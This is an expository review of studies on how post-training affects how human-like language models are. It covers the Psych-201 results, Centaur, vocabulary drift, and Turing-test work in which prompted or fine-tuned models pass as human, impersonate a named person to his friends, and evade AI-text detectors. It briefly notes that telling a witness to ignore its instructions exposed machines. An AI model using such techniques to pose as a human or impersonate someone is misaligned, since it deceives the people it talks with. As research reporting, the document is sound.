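The second and third models have almost the same loss for different reasons. The second correctly predicts which option most people choose but underestimates how often people choose the other, while the third gets the majority's choice wrong.

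In experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues found that the post-trained models' most probable option matched people's choices less often than the base models' did. Post-training must therefore have changed which option the models rank first, because added certainty alone would raise the loss but leave the last column unchanged. Excess certainty may still account for part of the loss.

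### Approved behaviour and actual behaviour

A model might favour the wrong option partly because raters reward answers they approve of, and people often behave in ways they would not approve of. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this idea on 120 pairs of base and post-trained models. The models predicted 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games, such as haggling over a price or buying from a seller who may lie about quality. In 213 of 235 valid comparisons, the base model's predictions correlated better with what people did than the post-trained model's.

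In such games people bluff, hold grudges and punish partners who treat them badly. A buyer who has been cheated twice may refuse a good offer in the third round. A rater who sees that refusal in a chatbot's answer might well mark it down, and training would then make the model less likely to predict such refusals.

The pattern reversed in simpler settings. Post-trained models beat base models in 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between two lotteries. Even in the bargaining game, they won 61 to 32 in the first round, before the players had any history, and lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. In single-round games, people stay fairly close to the Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The post-trained models' predictions were also closer to it than the base models' were. This is good evidence that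 post-training doesn't simply damage a model's knowledge of people, since damage should make its predictions worse in every kind of game.

The reversal seems to conflict with the Psych-201 results, where post-training made predictions worse in every kind of experiment, including economic games and risky choices. Scoring may explain the difference. A correlation is high whenever the model's probabilities rise and fall with people's choices, even if those probabilities are much too extreme, but the loss used for Psych-201 penalises extreme probabilities heavily. A post-trained model could therefore have a better correlation but a worse loss.

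### A computational Turing test

Experiments record choices, but chatbots mostly produce text. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) measured how easily software can tell a model's writing from a person's. They had nine open models write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, with each reply imitating a particular user described in the prompt. They then trained a classifier, a small language model that labels replies as human or AI, on equal numbers of each and tested it on replies it hadn't seen. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

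The classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. The hardest models to detect were versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus without instruction tuning. Size didn't help, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters was no more convincing than much smaller ones.

Including examples of the user's earlier replies and relevant past posts in the prompt made the text harder to detect. With the best setups, detection accuracy on text from the models without instruction tuning fell to between 75% and 85%. The researchers then had each model write 20 replies and used a second classifier to pick the most human-looking one, which lowered detection accuracy to between 70% and 80%.

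Emotional tone (how positive, negative or abusive a reply was) remained the clearest marker separating human text from AI text after differences in length, hashtags and emojis had shrunk. For instruction-tuned models, some of this gap is presumably deliberate, because companies pay workers to help make chatbots polite.

How human a reply looked was almost unrelated to how close it was in meaning to the user's real reply. The most human-looking of the 20 replies was also the closest in meaning only 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% for a random pick.

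The evidence about instruction tuning is weaker here than in Psych-201. Only Llama and Mistral were tested both with and without it, and the two Mistral models came from different releases. Most of the models were small. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled replies can use differences too slight for a reader to notice, so its accuracy doesn't predict how often people would spot the AI.

### Why raters' choices reduce variety

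The loss of variety may start with the raters. Psychologists have long found that people like things that are familiar and easy to take in. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters therefore favour typical text, and that training turns this mild preference into a strong one.

Suppose the score that raters' choices give to an answer has two parts:

score = real quality + α × log(base model's probability of the answer)

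The base model's probability stands in for familiarity, because the model learned it from a vast amount of ordinary text. The number α says how much raters care about familiarity. Putting this score into the exact solution for RLHF gives:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α / penalty weight) × e^(real quality / penalty weight)

If α is zero, the exponent is 1, and answers of equal quality keep their relative shares. RLHF would then remove bad answers without narrowing the choice among good ones. If α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, which has the same effect on equally good answers as lowering the temperature.

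For example, suppose a base model tells three equally funny jokes about coffee 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α equals the penalty weight, the exponent is 2 and the most familiar joke's share rises to 66%. If α is five times the penalty weight, its share rises to 95%. The share rises because raters used familiarity to choose between equally funny jokes, and training consistently reinforced that choice.

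To check that raters have this preference, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset, using only pairs that human raters had scored as equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when its relative typicality was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. But the more typical of two equally correct answers may also be clearer or better organised, so raters may have had good reasons for part of this preference.

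The loss of variety is large. *Verbalized Sampling* tracks variety in Tulu, an open model with 70 billion parameters, through its training. Its score measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, with zero for identical answers. The score fell from 22.5% for the base model to 5.3% after preference training. Much of the variety was still available, though. When the model was prompted for several answers with a probability for each, the score stayed around 15%.

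This narrowing makes a model less human-like in a way that can be hard to notice in a single conversation. A stale joke about coffee seems perfectly human coming from one person, but not when a thousand people all tell the same one.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that it can raise or lower a model's variety toward that of the target text, depending on the model and the data. This is consistent with the loss, which is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as the workers do. Preference training, by contrast, has repeatedly reduced variety, and collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the effect if the raters share a preference for conventional answers. In practice, supervised fine-tuning can also reduce variety, as it did in Tulu before preference training.

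### "Nuanced" and other favourite words

Raters' preferences may also explain some of the vocabulary that readers now associate with chatbots. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, took 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before such chatbots were widely available. They had the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama model continue the first half of each abstract, then counted the words.

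| Word | Base model, uses per million words | Post-trained model, uses per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |

The post-trained model used "nuanced" over 8,300% more often than the base model did, but that figure is imprecise because the base model used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words. The overall pattern is more reliable. Of the 814 words the post-trained model used significantly more than the base model did, it also used 813 significantly more than the human scientists had in the second halves of the same abstracts.

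To find out whether raters like such words, the researchers made 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length. In each pair, one abstract had many of the words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people, mostly from Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After the researchers excluded inattentive participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices favoured the abstract with more of the words.

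Raters might not notice a preference this slight, and it may not fully explain such large increases. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 52.4% corresponds to a score gap of about 0.1. With a penalty weight of 0.1, ideal training would raise the favoured version's likelihood relative to the other about 2.6-fold, far less than an 80-fold rise. Much weaker penalties could produce larger increases, but other parts of post-training may also have contributed. The two Llama versions also differ in instruction tuning and safety training, although Juzek and Ward know of no evidence that either causes word overuse.

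When the wordier-sounding version in a pair contained "nuanced", 46.6% of choices favoured it, against 54.5% in the other pairs. Participants may have learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), found hints that people treat "delve" differently from other overused words. If people now recognise such words as signs of AI, raters hired today might train a model away from words that earlier raters had encouraged.

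It is also unclear whether this is a matter of taste. A person skimming an unfamiliar medical abstract may take formal words as a sign of quality, and might choose differently with more time or knowledge of the subject. Some commentators have suggested that the words are more common in the raters' varieties of English, but follow-up work has not supported this.

### Aiming at the right answer

Raters' preferences can't explain the whole loss of human-likeness, because a model also becomes less like people when it gets better at answering questions. If 60% of people know that Sydney is not the capital of Australia, a model that assigns the right answer a 99% probability is more accurate than they are, but it predicts their answers worse than a model that assigns it 60%.

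Reasoning training, which aims at correct answers, had the largest average effect in Psych-201. The gaps were widest in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up the shortcuts and biases in human reasoning, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. For language, they suggest that a base model already models how people use words, so training it for any other goal is likely to move it away from that. Both explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them by changing one part of the training at a time.

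The effect of image training, 0.07, suggests a third cause. Learning to process pictures has little to do with raters' taste or correct reasoning, so part of the loss may come from any further training that doesn't aim to match people. The image models may also have had other post-training, which would weaken this inference.

What a company could do about the gap depends on its cause. Different raters or clearer instructions might reduce stock phrases and conventional jokes without making answers less accurate. The gap that comes from correctness is harder to close. A model that always recognizes "seaplane" as a word will differ from a group of people who sometimes miss it, no matter who rates the model's answers, and most users would not want the model to miss it too.

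### Centaur, a model trained on what people did

Post-training can also make a model more human-like. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments.

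The team used ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The model read a transcript, and the loss counted only the tokens that recorded the participant's responses, so training rewarded the model for predicting each response, whether or not the response was correct. The team left the original model's parameters unchanged and trained a set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training took about five days on a single processor.

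The table gives the average loss in predicting people, where lower is better. None of these participants' responses were in the training data.

| Test | Base model | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| A familiar kind of task with three options instead of two | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from the training data | 1.92 | 1.65 |

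In the second test, the training data described spaceships searching for treasure on other planets, while the new experiment used magic carpets. Centaur also predicted people's behaviour better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments where the team compared them. When it played one of the games itself, with its own earlier choices as the history, it averaged 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8.

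The later Psych-201 study tested Centaur on further tasks that were not in its training data. Centaur matched people better than its base model did, with an average effect size of 0.28. The standard error was 0.10, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. The effect is in the opposite direction to those of instruction tuning and reasoning training, and is probably larger. Centaur did not lose general ability, since it did about as well as its base model on standard performance tests and better on some.

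So human-likeness depends on the target of the training, not on post-training as such. Centaur and ordinary chatbots both learn from human data, but Centaur's data records how people behaved, including their mistakes. For chatbots, contracted workers usually write or choose what they think a good assistant should say.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object to the larger claim that Centaur is a step towards a theory of the human mind. Centaur was trained to match people's responses, so a good match is unsurprising, and very different mechanisms can produce the same responses. They also found that other language models, given a description of one of the tasks but not fine-tuned on it, fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. These are serious objections to treating Centaur as an explanation of human thought. They matter less for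 human-likeness, which concerns only how closely the output resembles a person's, though that last finding suggests that fine-tuning isn't always necessary for a good match.

Most of Centaur's tests involve predicting which of a few options someone will choose in an experiment, such as which of three slot machines they will try next. A model could do this very well and still write replies in conversation that nobody would mistake for a friend's.

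## What happens when models are prompted or trained to pass as human

Companies usually train chatbots not to pose as people, as OpenAI does in Project Lily, but several research teams have tried to make models pass as human. Some changed only the prompt, and others trained the model further.

### The three-party Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the person. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person. Some later tests used a single witness, which is probably easier for the machine because the interrogator has no person to compare it with.

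Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran Turing's three-party version of the test with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers from Prolific. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which witness they thought was human. Software delayed the models' messages according to their length, so instant replies would not give them away.

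Each model was given one of two prompts. The shorter one told the model it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and included background such as recent news. The longer one also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers picked this persona because it had worked best in an earlier trial of five prompts. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

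| Witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The study included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, to check whether the interrogators were guessing, because a model would also score about 50% if they were. They identified the person in 77% of ELIZA's games, so they were not guessing.

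The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score. Without a persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor Llama passed reliably. Both clearly failed with the undergraduates, though their scores with the Prolific workers were not significantly below 50%. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do it. GPT-4.5's ordinary post-training had evidently not removed its ability to sound like a person, since a short character description was enough to bring it out.

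### How a model can beat real people

A perfect imitation would score 50%, because neither witness would have an advantage. GPT-4.5's 73% means interrogators noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing all their verdicts would have given the right answer 73% of the time.

Jones and Bergen explain this by noting that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave, and GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a person better than the actual people did. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. The human witnesses also had no character to play, and might have done better if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

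Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often based their verdicts on the witness's writing style. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, perhaps because models are trained on many descriptions of experiences such as being in love. Typing nonsense or telling the witness to ignore its instructions worked best, but few interrogators tried either.

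Jones and Bergen think a model needs more than superficial tricks, such as slang, to pass, since it has to seem more human than about half of the real people it competes with. But slang alone could win a model a good share of its games if interrogators take it as a sign of a person and many of the real people write in full sentences.

### Longer games, and one in Finnish

Turing suggested five minutes, but that leaves little time to question a witness, so Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games that lasted 15 minutes, with nearly three times as many messages in each conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the new games used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. The extra ten minutes did not make GPT-5 or Llama easy to spot, although the interrogators were still strangers to both witnesses and apparently had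 no prize for being right.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finland. Models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In their games, which lasted 30 to 100 minutes, a judge questioned a person and GPT-5.2 and compared the answers. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and three undecided.

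GPT-5.2 passed by the researchers' criterion, but 36 games are too few to establish that it was indistinguishable from a person. Given the spread of the results, the gap between right and wrong verdicts in a larger sample could be as much as a third of all games, in either direction.

GPT-5.2 also wrote its own prompt. The researchers gave it the experiment description that the human participants had received and asked it for instructions that would let a model play the part convincingly. They added only a rule that the model's answers should be about as long as the person's. This suggests that newer models can work out much of what Jones and Bergen had to supply, though the length rule removed one of the easiest ways to spot a chatbot.

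The reasons the Finnish judges gave support the suspicion about slang. When judges relied on language, most often on colloquial words, they were wrong more often than right, by 35 percentage points. As an example of how such cues mislead, Segersven and Henttonen cite a judge who took a missing comma and a word like "gonna" as signs of a human writer. Judges did better when they asked about memories and tastes or tested for known weaknesses of language models. Yet they relied on language in a third of all rounds, and half of them started with it.

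### Imitating a particular person

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built the Personal Imitation Game, which uses friends as interrogators because they can judge whether a witness seems like someone they know, while strangers can judge only whether it seems like a person. The interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two players: the target, a friend who behaves normally, and an impersonator pretending to be that friend. They discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules ban personal questions that would immediately expose the impersonator, such as what the interrogator gave the target for a birthday.

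The team first had ten groups of three friends play without any AI. Interrogators identified the target in 17 of 30 rounds, barely better than chance. With the obvious questions banned, people are poor at recognising their friends in a short text chat, so an AI can pass as a friend without being a very good imitation.

The researchers then built a system to impersonate the paper's lead author. They had an archive of 434,085 messages from his conversations between 2013 and 2024, a personality questionnaire, notes on his writing style, and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, software searched the archive for the 50 most relevant passages and added them to the prompt along with the questionnaire, style notes, and autobiography. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro without training it on the messages.

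Twenty of the target's friends took part, believing that all the players were human. They had known him for an average of six and a half years. In ten rounds, the system and a friend both impersonated him, and interrogators chose the system in seven. In 20 rounds, the system played against the target himself, and interrogators chose him in 13.

Both results are consistent with chance. If the interrogators had guessed at random, results at least this lopsided would have come up 34% of the time in the first contest and 26% in the second. The game therefore does not show that the system imitates the author better than his friends do, or that he is more convincing than the system. He was also at a disadvantage in the second contest because he had to answer two chats at once.

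When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, six of the 20 said they had suspected it. The main giveaway was exaggeration. The system used too many emojis, opened three messages with "Yo bruh", and wrote "let's gooooo" early in a chat, though the author tends to save it for the end. It also did not respond to an insult that he would have answered. In one game, the author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the interrogator had been to a bachelor party. The system received the same exchange but did not engage with it.

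Two other studies suggest that acquaintances are harder to fool than strangers. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), five strangers chose some simulated replies at least as often as the real person's, while seven acquaintances chose the real replies most often. In *IMPersona* (2025), people chatted for three minutes with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person. Wellyanto and colleagues report that the best system, which combined fine-tuning with a store of memories, reached 44.4%.

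Sounding like someone is also different from predicting what they would do. In Psych-201, facts about a participant's background hardly improved a model's predictions. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a study by Peng and colleagues in which models received more than 500 of a person's survey answers. The models' responses then correlated only weakly with that person's own, at 0.20, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

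### HAL, a reward for sounding human

A persona prompt doesn't change the model, but in *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) trained models to sound human, using transcripts that Jones and Bergen had released from their Turing tests. Hasan et al. dropped games with very short conversations, which left 557 games, each with one human and one AI witness. The original interrogators had correctly told the human from the AI in only 55% of these.

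To list the traits that separate people from models, the team first had GPT-5 read both conversations from each game, guess which witness was human, and give three to five reasons. It was right 65% of the time and produced 2,735 reasons. Software grouped similar reasons, and a language model condensed the groups into 32 traits.

GPT-5 then rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each trait. A logistic regression, a standard statistical method, found the weights that best separated human from AI witnesses. With all 32 traits it classified 77.5% of conversations correctly. The 16 traits with the largest weights did almost as well, at 77.1%, so the team kept only those:

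score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₆a₁₆ − 2.66

Here a₁ is the rating on the first trait, w₁ is its weight, and so on. Putting this score into the Bradley-Terry formula, in place of the gap between two answers' scores, gives the probability that the witness is human. These are some of the weights:

| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies | 1.37 |
| Small typos and uneven punctuation | 0.71 |
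| Lowercase texting style | 0.47 |
| Simple personal reasons for choices | 0.34 |
| Slang and abbreviations | −0.22 |
| Playful humour | −0.31 |
| Natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

If a witness's rating for brevity rises from 3 to 5, the score rises by 2.7, which multiplies the odds that the witness is human by about 16. The same rise in the rating for typos multiplies them by about 4.

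To turn the score into a training signal, the researchers invented 1,800 patients and had eight models write seven conversations for each. They scored every conversation and formed 7,175 pairs in which one scored clearly higher than the other. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train seven open models towards the higher-scoring conversations. Preferences were based on the score, so no contracted workers chose between answers.

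Finally, 69 people played the role of a doctor, chatted with two AI patients side by side, and said which seemed more human. Across 326 comparisons, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way had a win rate of 61.8%, compared with 53.6% for the same model before the training and 34.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Each model took part in just over 200 comparisons, so some of the 8-point gain could be chance. Every opponent was another AI, so the test can't show whether the trained model would pass for a person.

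### Likeness or its surface cues

The weights are based on whether each witness was actually a person or a model, not on what interrogators believed. Brief replies and typos distinguished people from models in these games, so a model that adopts them becomes more human-like in that sense. But people send short messages because typing takes effort, and they make typos because they are in a hurry or using a phone. A model can reproduce both without otherwise behaving like someone in a hurry.

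The negative weights show how closely the score is tied to one set of games. Applied generally, they would imply that people use less natural phrasing than machines and ask fewer natural questions, which nobody thinks is true. Many of the AI witnesses played a young person who uses slang, which is probably why slang and humour looked like signs of a machine. Each weight also measures only what a trait adds once the other 15 are in the calculation. Hasan and colleagues warn against reading the weights as a universal measure of human-likeness.

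Training hard against this score could therefore go wrong as it can with any flawed reward model. Brevity, the trait with the largest weight, changed the most in the Qwen model. The model also came to vary less between conversations in brevity and in how often it asked follow-up questions, whereas real patients differ from one another in both.

On the other hand, the score also worked on conversations unlike the ones it came from. In a separate set of medical dialogues, a randomly chosen human conversation scored higher than a randomly chosen AI one about 91% of the time, although the AI was the much older GPT-3.5. The people who played doctors relied on similar cues. When asked how they had decided, 22 of 55 mentioned brevity. The model seems to have learned some real texting habits from HAL, and those habits are the easiest ones to copy.

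### Fine-tuning on one author's books

Literary prose is a harder test of style than texting. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. Both wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of an award-winning author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The writers earned $75 an excerpt and had no time limit.

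In the first condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt as the writers, with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and an outline of what should happen in the excerpt. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and trained the copy to write each passage from its description. They left out the passages that the writers and models would later imitate.

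The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. Both groups judged which excerpt better captured the author's style and which was better written. The writers never judged their own work.

The study reports its results as odds ratios, which can make a preference sound stronger than it is. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, its odds of winning are p / (1 − p) and the human excerpt's odds are (1 − p) / p. The odds ratio divides the first by the second:

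odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 1 means readers had no preference, and an odds ratio of 16 means they chose the AI excerpt 80% of the time. The table gives both odds ratios and percentages, with the percentages for prompting calculated from the odds ratios.

| Readers and question | Prompted: odds ratio | Prompted: AI chosen | Fine-tuned: odds ratio | Fine-tuned: AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
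| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

When the models were only prompted, the trained writers strongly preferred the human work, but general readers thought the AI excerpts were better written. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI excerpts on both questions. Pangram, an AI-writing detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones.

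Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing the chatbot's habits. Among the prompted excerpts, the trained writers tended to dislike text that Pangram rated as more likely to be AI-written, and clichés explained some of this. The link largely disappeared after fine-tuning. General readers didn't much mind the excerpts with high Pangram scores, even before fine-tuning. The amount of text an author had published made little difference to the results, and fine-tuning and generating text typically cost $81 per author.

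The second contest was uneven, because each fine-tuned model had trained on an author's complete works while the prompt gave the writers 20 passages. The writers could have read more, but few people would read a novelist's complete works for $75. They also had not trained to imitate other authors. A 450-word passage with a supplied outline doesn't test plot or structure, which Chakrabarty and colleagues say models could not yet manage over a whole book. The result is strong evidence about style in short passages, and it came from a model that was already old by 2026.

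It also separates a model's writing ability from its assistant style, which ordinary post-training tends to blend. GPT-4o had learned to write like a well-behaved assistant, and experts disliked the result. When its training examples came from one distinctive writer instead of many people describing good answers, the same model could write prose that experts preferred to their colleagues'.

### Who has to be fooled

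"Fully human-like" has no clear meaning until someone specifies who the judge is and what the judge may do. In Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues' *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), 203 people read real and AI-written Reddit discussions side by side but could not ask questions. They picked out the human discussion 66% of the time when GPT-4o had written the other. Jones and Bergen's interrogators, who could ask questions, picked out the human in 79% of games against GPT-4o. The tests differ in other ways too, but being able to ask questions probably helps.

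Bouleimen and colleagues' models fooled people 39% of the time overall. The researchers count this as a pass because it is above 30%, a threshold that comes from Turing's prediction about machines around the year 2000. A perfect imitation would fool a judge choosing between two texts half the time.

A model that passes as human in text may not pass in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged spoken dialogues were right about 73% of the time. Specialists may also notice things that other people miss. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. Chakrabarty and colleagues' specialists preferred the fine-tuned excerpts, but they were judging style and quality, not trying to identify the AI's writing.

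Software is often better than people at telling models from humans. HAL's simple regression correctly classified 77% of conversations from games in which people had been right 55% of the time. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reports that the best language model it tested picked the human dialogue out of a pair 78% of the time. Excerpts from the fine-tuned models evaded two detectors, but a detector trained on text from those models might still catch them.

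*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) also found that simple AI judges were better than human judges at telling AI responses from human ones, in tests that ranged from conversation to describing pictures. A model's success at imitating people was barely related to its scores on standard performance measures. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) later expanded the work to 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges.

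The strictest standard would be that no judge, human or software, could do better than chance with any amount of text. Small differences matter under this standard because they add up. A judge who is right 55% of the time after one conversation would be right about 84% of the time by taking a majority vote over 101 conversations with the same two witnesses, and 99.9% of the time over 1,001. This assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, which people's mistakes probably aren't, since tripling the length of the Turing test did not help them. But over years of chats, a friend can notice that someone always ends with "let's gooooo", and a person who talks to the same companion chatbot every day would have the same opportunity to notice its habits.
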